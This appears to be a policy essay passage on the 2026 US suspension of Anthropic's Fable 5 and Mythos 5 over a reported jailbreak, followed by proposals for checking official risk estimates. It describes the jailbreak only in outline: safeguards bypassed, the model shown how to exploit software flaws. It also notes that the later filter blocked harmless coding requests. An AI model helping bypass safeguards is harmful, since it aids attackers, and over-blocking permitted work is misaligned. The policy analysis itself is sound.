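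Chips are physical goods, so officials can at least count and trace them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, and criticises the US government for applying such controls to software in June 2026.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to that model and to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

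The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The administration said it feared attackers could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

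Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but most of the models were publicly available, so others could repeat the tests.

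If the tests were right, the suspension removed very little danger. Suppose that without the suspension, attackers using the technique would have done an average of $1 billion of damage over the same period. If only Fable 5 could have helped them, the suspension would have prevented all of it. If 95% of them could have switched to another model, it would have prevented $50 million of damage while cutting off a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

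In the government's defence, officials had about a day to decide, and precautionary reasoning favours reversible steps such as a short suspension. But the legal tool they chose fitted badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied it to all foreigners. Regulators had also treated cloud computing as a service, outside the scope of export controls.

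Critics also doubted that the government was even-handed. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the process was wrong even if the technical evidence was sound, because one company's unvalidated claims decided what happened to another company's product. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models and can impose milder remedies than a shutdown. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

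*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had promised it earlier access to its most capable models and added a filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

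The government soon intervened again by asking OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first. OpenAI did so before releasing the model publicly on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). After the Hugging Face attack, members of the House of Representatives proposed a law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), until Congress passes such a law, developers have to accept that officials can suspend their main products with little warning.

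*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the administration had developed a framework for reviewing new models but still hadn't published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Until they can see the framework, companies can't plan for it and citizens can't judge whether it is reasonable.

### Checking an official estimate

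Before a government acts on an estimate that most experts reject, it can ask a separate team to argue against the estimate. The team needs access to the same secret evidence, and its members' careers shouldn't depend on the officials they criticise. If possible, they should actually disagree with the estimate. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups thought of more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

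The government should also publish the team's objections. The US intelligence agencies' secret 2002 report on Iraq's weapons named the agencies that disagreed with its conclusions. The public version didn't name them, and it left out the air force's dissent about Iraqi drones, as the Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004. Readers therefore had good reason to think the agencies agreed more than they did.

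Officials can often publish a probability without revealing the evidence behind it. For example, in June 2026 the Commerce Department could have announced a 15% chance that attackers would use the jailbreak to do $100 million of damage within six months, and estimated how much of that damage a suspension would prevent. Critics could then have disputed each number separately. One forecast would be little evidence of the department's judgment, but after 50 such decisions the public could check the department's calibration.

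An expiry date limits the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion a month and has an 80% chance of being a mistake. The expected cost of the mistake is $2.4 billion if the restriction lapses after three months and $48 billion if it stays in force for five years. But legislators may extend a temporary law without much thought. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government several surveillance powers set to expire at the end of 2005, and it kept renewing some of them until 2020.

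A review is more useful if officials decide beforehand which results would change their minds. Those in charge of the swine flu programme never did this. The order against Anthropic could have been written to lapse if independent testers got the same results from other public models, and to continue if they found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks. Testers could probably have checked the first condition within days. A government that decides not to restrict AI can likewise name in advance the test result that would make it reconsider.
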